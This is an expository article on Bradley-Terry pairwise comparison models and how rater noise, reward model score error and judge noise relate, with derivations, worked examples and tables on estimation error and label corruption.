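# Bradley-Terry comparison noise and the noise it implies in reward model scores

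## How does a reward model learn scores from comparisons, and where does noise enter?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score, meant to track how good the response is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training, developers use the score to push a language model toward responses people like. After training, they can also use it to pick the best of the model's several attempts at answering a prompt. The score stands in for the true reward, written r, which is the quality that human raters respond to when they judge an answer. Nobody can measure r directly.

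Raters usually compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, rather than giving numerical scores. The reward model has to infer a score for each response from many of these comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes training on comparisons as common practice, with ratings mostly kept as side information. Some early projects let raters mark how strongly they preferred one response on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced each answer to a single bit before training.

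### Why raters compare

People use numerical scales inconsistently. One rater's 7 is another's 5, and the same rater's scores may drift over an afternoon. Comparisons avoid this problem because they don't require a scale. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, give the example of an optometrist, who shows patients two lenses and asks which is better rather than asking them for their prescription.

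Researchers who measure image quality have long known this. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) describes a rating study in which each of seven sessions produced a different quality scale, so the researchers had to run eight more experiments to align the scales.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. They had 15 experts, five for each category of painting, judge 150 Chinese paintings both by comparing them and by rating them from 1 to 5. Agreement between the experts, measured by Kendall's W (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical rankings), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Each expert made 612 comparisons but only 50 ratings for each aesthetic dimension. Comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers equalized the number of judgments. Rating scales pose much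 the same difficulty for chatbot answers as for paintings.

The same experiment also shows a drawback of comparisons, which ranked the paintings only in arbitrary units. Zhao and colleagues needed some of the ratings to place a painting on the 1-to-5 scale.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from verdicts to numbers, one needs a rule linking the two. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each item produces a fluctuating impression, normally distributed around a fixed value, and that a person picks whichever impression happens to be stronger at the time. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented the version that reward models now use. Each item i has a positive strength p_i, and it beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing the strength as exp(r_i/β) turns this into a statement about rewards:

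P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)/β))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, usually written σ, applied to (r_i − r_j)/β. The noise scale β sets how large the reward difference must be for raters to agree reliably.

| Reward difference, in units of β | Probability that a rater prefers the better response |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.98 |

A reward difference of 1 is hard to interpret without knowing β, because it corresponds to 88% agreement when β = 0.5 but only 62% when β = 2.

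The literature uses β for several different quantities. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) simulates raters using a "rationality constant" β that multiplies the reward. It is the inverse of the β used here, so a large value means a nearly perfect rater and β = 0 means coin flips. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has yet another β. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, works out that it equals the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model divided by the raters' noise scale.

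The Bradley-Terry formula contains only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes no probability. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) therefore describes the model as identifiable only up to an additive constant. The model also assumes that a true reward exists. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) raises the philosophical point that if comparisons are the only access to rewards, it is unclear whether any meaningful true reward exists beyond the ordering.

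### From verdicts to a loss

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought the Bradley-Terry model into deep learning as a way to learn rewards, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and trained a neural network on the choices. They found that comparisons were easier for people to provide than numerical scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning. Language model developers then applied the same method to text. Lambert describes the usual network as a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number.

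The loss follows in a few steps. Let s_w be the score of the response that the rater preferred and s_l the score of the other. With β set to 1, as is conventional, the model gives the rater's actual verdict the probability

exp(s_w) / (exp(s_w) + exp(s_l)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_w − s_l))) = σ(s_w − s_l)

where the middle step divides top and bottom by exp(s_w). Good scores are those that make the whole set of recorded verdicts as probable as possible. If the verdicts are independent, the probability of the set is a product with one factor per comparison, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Flipping the sign gives something to minimize, which for each comparison is

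loss = −log σ(s_w − s_l)

The quantity in brackets is the score gap. The loss is 0.69 when the gap is 0, 0.13 when the network scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 when it scores it 2 points lower. The size of the loss's derivative with respect to the gap measures how strongly each comparison pushes the two scores. It equals the probability that the network had given to the opposite verdict, which is 0.12 when the preferred response is 2 points ahead and 0.88 when it is 2 points behind.

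Suppose 73 of 100 raters prefer one response to another. In training, the 73 verdicts push the gap between the two responses' scores up and the other 27 push it down. These balance where σ(gap) = 0.73, at a gap of about 1. The amount of disagreement therefore determines how far apart the scores end up. If all 100 raters had agreed, the loss on that pair would keep falling as the gap grew, so no finite gap would minimize it.

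The loss does not include β, so the network's scores are in units of β and estimate r/β plus some constant.

The logistic rule also implies that errors vanish as the difference grows. Christiano and colleagues did not believe this was true of real people, so they assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, whatever the clips show. Under that assumption, a difference of 4β gives 93% agreement instead of 98%, and agreement never exceeds 95%, however large the difference. Lee and colleagues also give their simulated raters a separate probability of accidental mistakes. Standard reward model training does not correct for these random errors.

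### Two ways to pick a response

In best-of-n, a system samples n responses to one prompt, scores each with a reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one.

In a knockout tournament, the system pairs off the n candidates, asks a judge which one in each pair is better, and drops the losers. It repeats this with the winners until one candidate remains, which takes n − 1 comparisons in total.

The judge in a tournament can be a reward model, in which case it compares two scores. More often it is a language model that reads both responses side by side, which is called pairwise judging. In pointwise judging, the judge scores each response alone. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) points out that a pairwise judge need not define a global score, because it may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

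### Three kinds of noise

Suppose a language model gives four answers to the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue". Answer A is clear and correct, B is correct but rambles, C is correct but far too technical, and D claims that the sky reflects the sea. The numbers below are made up, with β = 1 and the scores shifted to the same average as the true rewards so that the two columns are comparable.

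| Answer | True reward | Score from the trained model | Score noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.9 | +0.9 |
| C | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| D | −2.0 | −2.1 | −0.1 |

**Label noise** is the randomness in the recorded preferences. A is better than B by one β, so each rater has a 27% chance of marking B as the winner. Among ten raters, A fails to get a majority about one time in ten. Among a hundred, this practically never happens, and the share who choose A settles near 73%. More data can average out this noise, at least if the raters err independently and the Bradley-Terry model describes them correctly.

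In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model differed from the noiseless ones in 33.6% of 300,000 cases, about the rate expected if the two scores in every pair differed by 0.7β. The scaling trend the researchers had found with clean labels still held, with a slightly looser fit. They suspect that it takes more samples for the noise to average out.

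**Score noise** is the gap between a response's score and its true reward after training. In the table, the model overrates B by 0.9 and underrates A by 0.5, so best-of-4 returns B, and would do so again if the same responses were rescored. A typical reward model always gives the same score to the same prompt and response, so averaging repeated scores doesn't reduce the error. The error looks random only across many responses, some of which the model overrates and some of which it underrates.

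Some of this error is label noise that training failed to average out, and some is unrelated to raters' indecision. For example, the training data may have contained no answers like B, or the model's scores may rise with length because long answers often won in that data. Retraining on more comparisons could shrink the error, but it is fixed for the current model.

Analyses of best-of-n usually model this noise. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) writes the score as the true utility, scaled and shifted, plus a noise term for each response. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* likewise gives each candidate a true value and one fixed judge score that correlates with it imperfectly. Both use the normal distribution for convenience.

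**Judge noise** is sampled anew at each query. Suppose the developer asks a language model, instead of a reward model, whether A or B is better. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the judge may pick A the first time and B when asked the same question again.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority, and for 28% of the questions more than 20% did. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, so this is something of a stress test. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so some of the flips may come from position rather than chance. Larger judges are also inconsistent. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most self-consistent judge on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, was Qwen 3,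 which gave the same judgment in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

Repeating the query helps. In Yagubyan's data, a majority over 11 repeats matched the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability on average. But repetition can't correct the verdict that the judge converges to. One of the two judges favored the answer in first position on 21 of the 29 questions, and a bias like that behaves like score noise because it remains after any number of repeats. Guan and Du address position bias by running each comparison twice, once in each order, and choosing a winner at random when the verdicts disagree. This removes much of the bias but adds some randomness.

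The noise scale β describes noise in the raters' comparisons, not error in the trained network's scores. When raters disagree a lot (a large β), the network can still learn nearly exact scores if there are enough raters and it generalizes well. It can also give very inaccurate scores to answers unlike those in the comparisons, even if the raters never disagreed.

The randomness in a person's comparisons is different from the error in a trained reward model's scores, but the two are easy to confuse because they can be written in the same form. One standard derivation of the Bradley-Terry model, which Kruzhilov recalls, adds a separate random term to each response's true reward and assumes the rater prefers the response with the larger total. The terms are drawn from a skewed distribution called the Gumbel. Best-of-n analysis also starts with a true reward plus noise on each score, but there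 the noise is the trained model's error. It remains to work out what can be inferred about the error in a single score from knowing only that comparisons follow a logistic rule.

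## What noise on single scores does a logistic comparison rule imply?

In economics, a random utility model treats a rater's impression of each response as its true reward plus a random term. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the version with Gumbel noise to describe preference labelers, and calls it standard.

Gumbel noise on each response produces a logistic comparison rule, but several other kinds of noise produce exactly the same comparisons. An analyst of best-of-n therefore can't infer from raters' logistic choices that each response carries Gumbel noise of a known size, and then apply that noise to the scores. Even if the inference worked, it would give the noise in a rater's impressions, not the noise in a trained model's scores.

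### From Gumbel noise to the logistic rule

With Gumbel noise of scale β, the probability that a draw falls below x is exp(−exp(−x/β)). Statisticians mostly use this distribution for extremes, such as the highest level a river reaches in a year. Its upper tail is longer than its lower tail, so the top 1% of draws lie more than 4.0β above the mean, while the bottom 1% lie more than 2.1β below it.

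Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short derivation that he credits to Holman and Marley. It turns the noise into waiting times. Let Y be a random waiting time with an exponential distribution and a mean of 1, so that the chance of waiting longer than t is exp(−t). Then −β log Y is Gumbel noise with scale β. Since the strength p_i is exp(r_i/β), the impression that response i makes is

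r_i + noise_i = β log p_i − β log Y_i = −β log(Y_i / p_i)

The strongest impression therefore comes from the response with the smallest Y_i / p_i. Each of these ratios is also a waiting time, as if every response had an alarm clock that goes off at a random moment, on average sooner for a stronger response. Response i beats response j if its clock rings first. The probability density for i's clock ringing at time t is p_i exp(−p_i t), and the chance that j's clock is still silent at that point is exp(−p_j t). Multiplying the two and adding up over all times gives

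P(i preferred to j) = ∫ p_i exp(−(p_i + p_j)t) dt = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

This is the Bradley-Terry rule. It implies that the difference between two independent Gumbel draws has a logistic distribution with scale β, because the probability that the noise does not reverse a reward difference is a logistic function of that difference.

The standard deviation of the noise on each response is πβ/√6, or 1.28β. An EPFL course note lists the corresponding variance. The noise on the two responses is independent, so the variances add, and the standard deviation of the difference is √2 times as large, or 1.81β. The noise has a mean of 0.58β, which cancels in the difference because it is the same for both responses.

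These noise levels are large compared with typical differences in quality. In the blue-sky example, answer A was better than answer B by one β. The random part of a single comparison between them has a standard deviation of almost twice that, so 27% of comparisons favor B.

### The Gaussian version

Thurstone's own model, in its simplest form, has normal noise. If each response has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, the difference is normal with standard deviation σ√2, and

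P(i preferred to j) = Φ((r_i − r_j) / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, give the statistical names for the two rules: Gumbel noise leads to a logit likelihood and Gaussian noise to a probit likelihood.

The logistic and normal curves nearly coincide after a change of scale. As Camilli (1994) explains in *Origin of the Scaling Constant d = 1.7 in Item Response Theory*, a factor of 1.702 minimizes the largest gap between them. That gap is just under one percentage point. In the units used here, normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.70β on the difference between two scores, or 1.20β on each score, closely approximates the Bradley-Terry rule. The 1.20β figure is a little less than the 1.28β for Gumbel noise because more of the logistic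 distribution's spread comes from its tails.

The exact factor varies with the probability. Linacre, in *The Normal Cumulative Distribution Function*, finds that it is about 1.6 for nearly even pairs, 1.70 at a probability of 0.88 and 1.80 at 0.96. With the factor fixed at 1.702, the two rules compare as follows:

| Reward difference, in units of β | Gumbel noise on each response | Gaussian noise on each response |
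|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.722 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.880 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.991 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.9998 |

The small difference in the last row is large in relative terms. The worse response wins about once in 400 comparisons under Gumbel noise and once in 4,700 under Gaussian noise. But this is also where it would be hardest to tell from real data which rule holds. If raters answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, their errors would far outnumber the wins that either rule predicts for the worse response.

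Thurstone chose the normal distribution tentatively and suggested that researchers might try others. Decades of data did little to settle which distribution to use. Yellott notes that a large set of pair comparisons that the biologist Richard Dawkins published in 1969 fits the Bradley-Terry rule and Thurstone's about equally well.

### Pairs show only the difference

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes a reward model that returns a probability distribution for each response's quality instead of one number. It describes the Bradley-Terry model as the special case in which that distribution is a Gumbel of fixed shape. But the proof in its appendix assumes only that the difference between two responses' qualities is logistic, which is a weaker assumption and all that the Bradley-Terry rule requires.

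To see why, write D for the cumulative distribution function of the difference between two noise terms. Response i wins when its reward advantage is larger than the noise difference working against it, so

P(i preferred to j) = D(r_i − r_j)

This formula depends on the distribution of the noise on a single response only through D. In 1957, Adams and Messick showed that independent noise gives the Bradley-Terry rule if and only if D is logistic. Yellott asked which noise distributions have a logistic difference. The Gumbel distribution does, but it is not the only one.

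The simplest alternative to Gumbel noise is reversed Gumbel noise, which flips the sign of both noise terms. Their difference changes from e_1 − e_2 to e_2 − e_1, which has the same distribution because the two terms are independent and interchangeable. Every pairwise probability therefore stays the same, so no number of pairwise comparisons would be enough to tell which kind of noise describes the raters. The flip does move the long tail from the right to the left, so a response occasionally seems far worse than it is, rather than far better.

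Some less obvious noise distributions also produce logistic differences. A distribution's characteristic function, φ(t), is the average of exp(itX) over its draws X. It describes the distribution as a combination of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. The difference between two independent draws has the characteristic function φ(t)φ(−t), which equals the squared amplitude |φ(t)|² and so doesn't depend on the phases. Any other noise distribution with the same amplitudes therefore gives the same pairwise choices. In 1964, Laha constructed a distribution that is neither Gumbel nor reversed Gumbel, but for which the difference between two independent draws is still logistic. The formula for its characteristic function fills at least a page, and Yellott remarks that nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it.

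Normal noise is an exception, because Cramér proved in 1936 that if the difference between two independent terms is normal, both terms must be normal. So if comparisons followed Thurstone's rule exactly, we could infer that the noise on single responses is normal. This is little help in practice, since Thurstone's rule and the logistic rule differ by less than a percentage point, and the logistic rule is compatible with several noise shapes.

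Pairwise comparisons determine the size of the noise on each response's score if the noise terms are independent and have the same distribution. The variance of their difference is then twice the variance of each, so each has a standard deviation of 1.28β, whether the noise distribution is Gumbel, reversed Gumbel or Laha's.

### Luce's choice axiom

Choices among three or more responses contain more information than choices between two. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule for such choices, the choice axiom. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) states it for an option a that belongs to a smaller group within a set. The probability of choosing a from the whole set equals the probability of choosing any member of the group from the whole set, times the probability of choosing a when only the group is on offer. If every option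 has some chance of being chosen, this is equivalent to saying that the odds of a against b don't depend on what else is available.

Luce proved that choices obey the axiom exactly when each option has a strength and wins in proportion to it:

P(i chosen from a set) = p_i / (sum of the strengths of all options in the set)

For two options, this formula is the Bradley-Terry rule. Gumbel noise gives the formula for any number of options, because the alarm-clock argument works for any number of clocks.

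Yellott proved the converse. If the noise terms are independent and identically distributed, and choices among three options obey the axiom, the noise must be Gumbel. The proof starts from what a three-way choice depends on. Response 1 wins if e_2 − e_1 is smaller than its reward advantage over response 2 *and* e_3 − e_1 is smaller than its advantage over response 3. Three-way choices therefore determine the joint distribution of two differences that have e_1 in common. The characteristic function of this joint distribution is

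φ(s) φ(t) φ(−s − t)

Suppose some other noise distribution, with characteristic function ψ, gave the same three-way choices at the same scale. Let h be the ratio ψ/φ. Then h(s)h(t)h(−s − t) = 1 for all s and t. Setting s to zero gives h(t)h(−t) = 1, and combining the two equations gives

h(s) h(t) = h(s + t)

The only ratios of characteristic functions that satisfy this condition have the form h(t) = exp(ibt), which corresponds to adding the constant b to every draw. The condition therefore determines the phases that pairwise comparisons do not, except for a constant shift that has no effect on choices.

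The division is allowed because the Gumbel's characteristic function is never zero. The argument fails for distributions whose characteristic function can be zero. In *On a functional equation related to Thurstone models* (1978), Yellott gave a pair of rapidly oscillating noise distributions that differ in shape but imply the same probabilities for every choice among three options. In *A note on equivalent Thurstone models* (1979), Yellott and Rockwell proved that, for any n, there are two distributions of different types that imply the same choice probabilities for up to n options but different ones for n + 1.

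### One strong answer and two weak ones

A small example shows how much the shape of the noise can matter. A strong answer has exp(r/β) = 2, and two weak answers each have exp(r/β) = 1. The strong answer's reward is 0.69β higher, and the Bradley-Terry rule gives it a 2/3 chance of winning a comparison with either weak answer.

To find its chance of being the best of the three, start from 1 and subtract the 1/3 chance of losing to each weak answer. This counts the cases in which it loses to both twice, so add them back once:

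P(best of three) = 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 + P(loses to both)

Pairwise data fix everything on the right except the last term.

With Gumbel noise, Luce's formula gives the strong answer a 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.500 chance of scoring highest of the three. It beats each weak answer with probability 2/3, so it loses to both with probability 1 − 2/3 − 2/3 + 1/2 = 1/6.

With reversed Gumbel noise, the impression is β log p_i + β log Y_i, so the answer whose clock takes the *longest* to ring gets the highest value. The average wait is 2 for the strong answer and 1 for each weak one, so the clocks ring at rates of 1/2, 1 and 1. The strong answer loses to each weak one with probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1) = 1/3. It loses to both when its clock rings first, which has probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1 + 1) = 0.2. Its chance of being best is therefore 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 + 0.2 = 8/15, or about 0.533.

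| Noise on each response | Strong answer beats a given weak one | Strong answer is best of three | Strong answer is worst of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| Gaussian, scaled to match the pairs | 0.667 | 0.516 | 0.183 |
| Reversed Gumbel | 0.667 | 0.533 | 0.200 |

With Gumbel noise, the strong answer usually loses because a weak answer got an unusually high draw, and a second weak answer adds another chance of that. With reversed Gumbel noise, the strong answer more often loses because its own draw was unusually low. Such a draw tends to make it lose to both weak answers at once, so its defeats overlap and it ranks first more often than with Gumbel noise. The tails matter more when best-of-n chooses among dozens of candidates.

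With three candidates the effect is small. *Generalized Thurstone models for ranking* (Yellott, 1980) reports a computer search in which the probability of a given ranking of three options never differed by more than 0.05 between the two kinds of noise. Yellott judges such a difference practically impossible to detect, which seems too pessimistic if judgments are easy to collect. With about 900 three-way choices, the gap between 0.500 and 0.533 would be two standard errors, although the choices would have to be independent and concern answers with known pairwise odds. Full rankings wouldn't help distinguish noise models that choices can't, because Yellott proved that if two models of this kind agree on all choices among n options, they also agree on all rankings of them.

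### Is the axiom a good reason to assume Gumbel noise?

Yellott offers a more intuitive argument for the Gumbel. Someone choosing between coffee, tea and milk should presumably be just as likely to choose coffee with ten identical cups of each drink as with one. Yellott showed that, among models with independent and identically distributed noise, only Gumbel noise has this property for every number of copies. Gumbel noise has it because the largest of k draws has the same distribution as a single draw shifted up by β log k, and this shift is the same for every drink.

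The coffee argument assumes that each identical cup gets its own noise. But a typical reward model gives identical responses the same score, so having ten copies of each candidate would not change the winner, whatever the distribution of the score noise. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that score noise is Gumbel.

The axiom is doubtful when only one option is duplicated. Suppose the two weak answers in the example are identical. A rater who prefers the strong answer two times out of three has no obvious reason to choose it less often after seeing a second copy of the weak one, but under the axiom its chance of being chosen must fall from 2/3 to 1/2. Best-of-n candidates often resemble one another because they come from the same language model, so this problem arises in the setting where an analyst would want to use the axiom.

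It also matters whether raters pick the best response or the worst. Luce found that if both kinds of choice depend on the same noisy impressions, they can't both obey his axiom unless all options are equally likely to win. Yellott's theorem explains this. Picking the lowest impression is the same as flipping all the signs and picking the highest, and flipping the signs turns Gumbel noise into reversed Gumbel noise. In the example, the strong answer would be picked as worst with probability 0.200 if those choices obeyed the axiom, but Gumbel noise gives 0.167. This conflict doesn't arise with two responses, because picking the better one also identifies the worse one. With three, assuming Gumbel noise means assuming that the axiom holds for choices of the best response but not the worst.

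### Noise that both responses share

The results so far assume independent noise. Suppose instead that something raises or lowers both impressions together, such as a rater in a generous mood or a prompt on a topic the rater enjoys. With a shared term c, response i wins if

r_i + c + e_i > r_j + c + e_j

and c cancels. It could be tiny or enormous, and could have any distribution, without changing a single choice. Adding more candidates doesn't help, since c also cancels when the rater picks the best of three or of thirty. Yellott concludes that without the assumption of independence there is no hope of identifying the noise distribution from choices.

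The figure of 1.28β per response also depends on the noise being independent between the two responses. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ on each response and correlation ρ between them, the standard deviation of the difference is σ√(2(1 − ρ)). Setting this to 1.70β approximates the Bradley-Terry rule, which gives σ = 1.20β for independent noise, 3.8β for a correlation of 0.9 and 12β for a correlation of 0.99. The pairwise probabilities are the same in all three cases.

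The same cancellation applies to a trained reward model's errors. If the model scores every response to one prompt 5 points too high, comparing those responses won't reveal the error, and best-of-n still picks the same response. The error matters only when someone compares scores across prompts.

### A logistic rule without noise on single responses

There may be no noise on single responses. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* mentions a derivation that doesn't use any. Among all sets of pairwise probabilities that match a given average success rate for each item, the Bradley-Terry probabilities have the greatest total entropy, so they leave individual outcomes as uncertain as possible. An analyst could adopt the model for this reason alone, as statisticians often adopt the normal distribution when they know only a mean and a variance.

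Dawkins's model of his own data is a more concrete case, though its curve is not quite logistic. Each option has a fixed threshold, and the only randomness is in a single level of excitation. The animal picks an option if the level clears only that option's threshold, and picks at random if it clears both. If the level clears neither, it is redrawn at random until it clears at least one. Yellott shows that for pairs, this model is indistinguishable from one with independent exponential noise on each option. For three options, no model with independent and identically distributed noise can reproduce it.

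Raters may also disagree because they have different tastes. If 73% of them always prefer A and 27% always prefer B, the recorded verdicts look the same as if every rater had a 73% chance of choosing A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* allows for both by giving each rater a separate set of rewards as well as Gumbel noise. Asking the same people about the same pair again would help tell these cases apart, since raters with fixed tastes would repeat their answers, but a dataset with one verdict per rater and pair doesn't include these repeat answers.

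## How much error do noisy comparisons leave in the learned score?

The noise in raters' impressions mostly averages out when training combines many comparisons. Some error remains because the number of comparisons is finite (estimation error), and some because the network also has to score responses that no rater saw (generalization error).

### Two responses and m raters

Estimation error is easiest to calculate when m raters compare the same two responses. Let p be the probability that a rater prefers the better one, and p̂ the share of the m raters who actually did. Training settles where σ(gap) = p̂, so in units of β

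estimated gap = log(p̂ / (1 − p̂))

The share p̂ has variance p(1 − p)/m. The slope of log(p/(1 − p)) is 1/(p(1 − p)), so a small error in the share becomes an error in the gap that is 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large. Variance grows with the square of that factor:

variance of estimated gap ≈ (1/(p(1 − p)))² × p(1 − p)/m = 1/(m p(1 − p))

The variance of the error is in units of β squared. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) prove in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* that, for any fixed number of items, the estimates converge to the true values as comparisons accumulate, and the distribution of their errors approaches a normal one. The remaining error is therefore roughly normal even if the raters' impressions were Gumbel.

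| True gap, in units of β | p | Standard error after 100 comparisons | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 130 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 240 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 1,400 |

The noise in a single comparison has a standard deviation of 1.81β. If raters could report the noisy reward difference they perceived, averaging 100 reports would leave a standard error of 0.18β. Recording only the winner of each of the 100 comparisons leaves a standard error of 0.20β when the two responses have equal rewards, and about four times as much when their rewards differ by 4β.

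The estimated score gap is noisier for lopsided pairs because almost every verdict is the same. If the better response wins 98 of 100 comparisons, the estimated gap is 3.9. If it wins 99, the estimate is 4.6, so one changed verdict moves it by 0.7. Near an even split, one changed verdict moves the estimate by only 0.04. With a true gap of 4, there is also a 16% chance that all 100 raters prefer the better response, in which case no finite gap fits the data.

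Lopsided pairs establish the order of the two responses, since a gap of 4 is more than five standard errors from zero, but they give little information about the size of the gap. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares this to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about the ability of either. Adding a third response can help. Comparing each of the two responses 50 times with one whose score is halfway between theirs would lower the standard error of the gap from 0.75 to 0.62, for the same 100 comparisons.

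The size of the error therefore depends on the reward. Scores are least certain for responses that are far better or far worse than everything raters compared them with, whereas best-of-n analyses usually assume equal noise on every candidate.

### Responses that nobody compared

Schools use the Bradley-Terry model to grade essays, with teachers comparing two at a time. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 101 such datasets, which suggested that about 10 comparisons per essay are generally enough for a reliable scale. In the paper's own simulations with moderate noise, replacing 30% of the outcomes with coin tosses had little effect on the ranking.

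Reward model datasets rarely have 10 comparisons per response. The largest dataset in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* has 300,000 comparisons, but each response appears in only one of them. A single comparison can't give a finite estimate of the score gap between two responses, so training on such data works only because the network generalizes across responses.

The last layer of a reward model shows how. It takes the network's internal description of a response, a list of numbers h, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that training changes only these weights. One comparison then changes the score of any third response by

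c × (h_winner − h_loser) · h

where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and summing, and c is a positive number that is larger for more surprising verdicts. The third response's score rises if its description has more in common with the winner's than with the loser's. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, find that when the whole network trains, the effect on other responses still runs mainly through these internal descriptions. DPO-style models, whose scores come from the language model's own probabilities, depend more on the exact words. Raising the score of one answer may not raise the score of a paraphrase, and may even lower it.

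Because the reward model scores every response with the same weights, label noise can average out over many similar responses, even if no pair is judged more than once. But if training leaves an error in the weights, each response's score is off by that error multiplied by the features that describe the response, so similar responses get similar errors.

Shen and colleagues give the formula for how much a dataset reveals about the weights, assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Write Δh for the difference between the two descriptions in a compared pair. The information in the data is

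I = sum over all comparisons of p(1 − p) Δh Δhᵀ

and the estimated gap between two new responses whose descriptions differ by d has a variance of about dᵀ I⁻¹ d. With one feature that differs by 1 in every pair, this is the earlier 1/(m p(1 − p)). With many features, the error depends on whether the compared pairs differed in the same ways as the new responses do.

Suppose raters don't care about length and compared only answers of equal length, but the network started out adding 0.5β per 100 words. Nothing in the training data corrects this, so every answer that is 300 words longer than its rivals gets an extra 1.5β. More verdicts on equal-length pairs would make the other weights more precise but would not reduce this error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyzes an extreme case, in which the learned reward is exactly right along every direction in the training data and wrong only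 outside them.

Reward models also disagree for reasons other than label noise. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the same language model with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models, again with different seeds. For one task, summarizing Reddit posts, all 25 learned from the same human comparisons, so randomness in the labels can't explain the differences between them. Among the largest models, accuracy on held-out comparisons averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time.

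Averaging several reward models removes part of the error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each model's error into a part common to all J models and a part of its own, and assume the parts are independent:

variance of the average error = variance of the common part + (variance of the individual part) / J

If half of the variance comes from error that all the models share, averaging five models reduces the variance by 40%, and averaging a thousand reduces it by only 50%. Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can measure the shared error from the scores alone, without outside evidence of quality. If every model overrates a response by 1, the scores are the same as if the response were better by 1. Eisenstein and colleagues give an example in which all of their models positively rated a long-winded reply that didn't answer the question.

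### Random and systematic label errors

Errors in the labels can average out or persist for the same reason. If someone swaps each label at random with probability ε, the chance that the better response wins changes from p to

ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If each label is flipped with probability ε, a response that would be preferred with probability p is instead preferred with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). For any ε below one half, this is above 0.5 whenever p is, so with enough data the learned scores keep the same order and only the gaps between them shrink. For example, flipping 16% of labels at random lowers the share that favor the better response from 88% to 76%, which shrinks the score gap from 2 to about 1.15.

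Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on a public set of human comparisons after swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. The average score gap had halved once roughly 16% of labels were swapped in an 86-million-parameter model, and roughly 33% in a 2-billion-parameter model. Yet swapping 10% of labels lowered pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model ranks the preferred response higher, by only 0.9 percentage points. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar resilience in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on graded preferences. Corrupting 25% of the labels at random lowered its accuracy on the RewardBench test from 0.843 to 0.804, and only fully random labels brought it close to chance, at 0.532.

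Swapping half of all labels leaves no information about quality, but Wu found that it produced a systematic error in which scores tended to rise with length. The correlation between score and length was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for clean labels. When Wu used this model for best-of-n, its scores for the selected responses rose steadily with n, but a model trained on clean labels scored those responses no higher than random ones.

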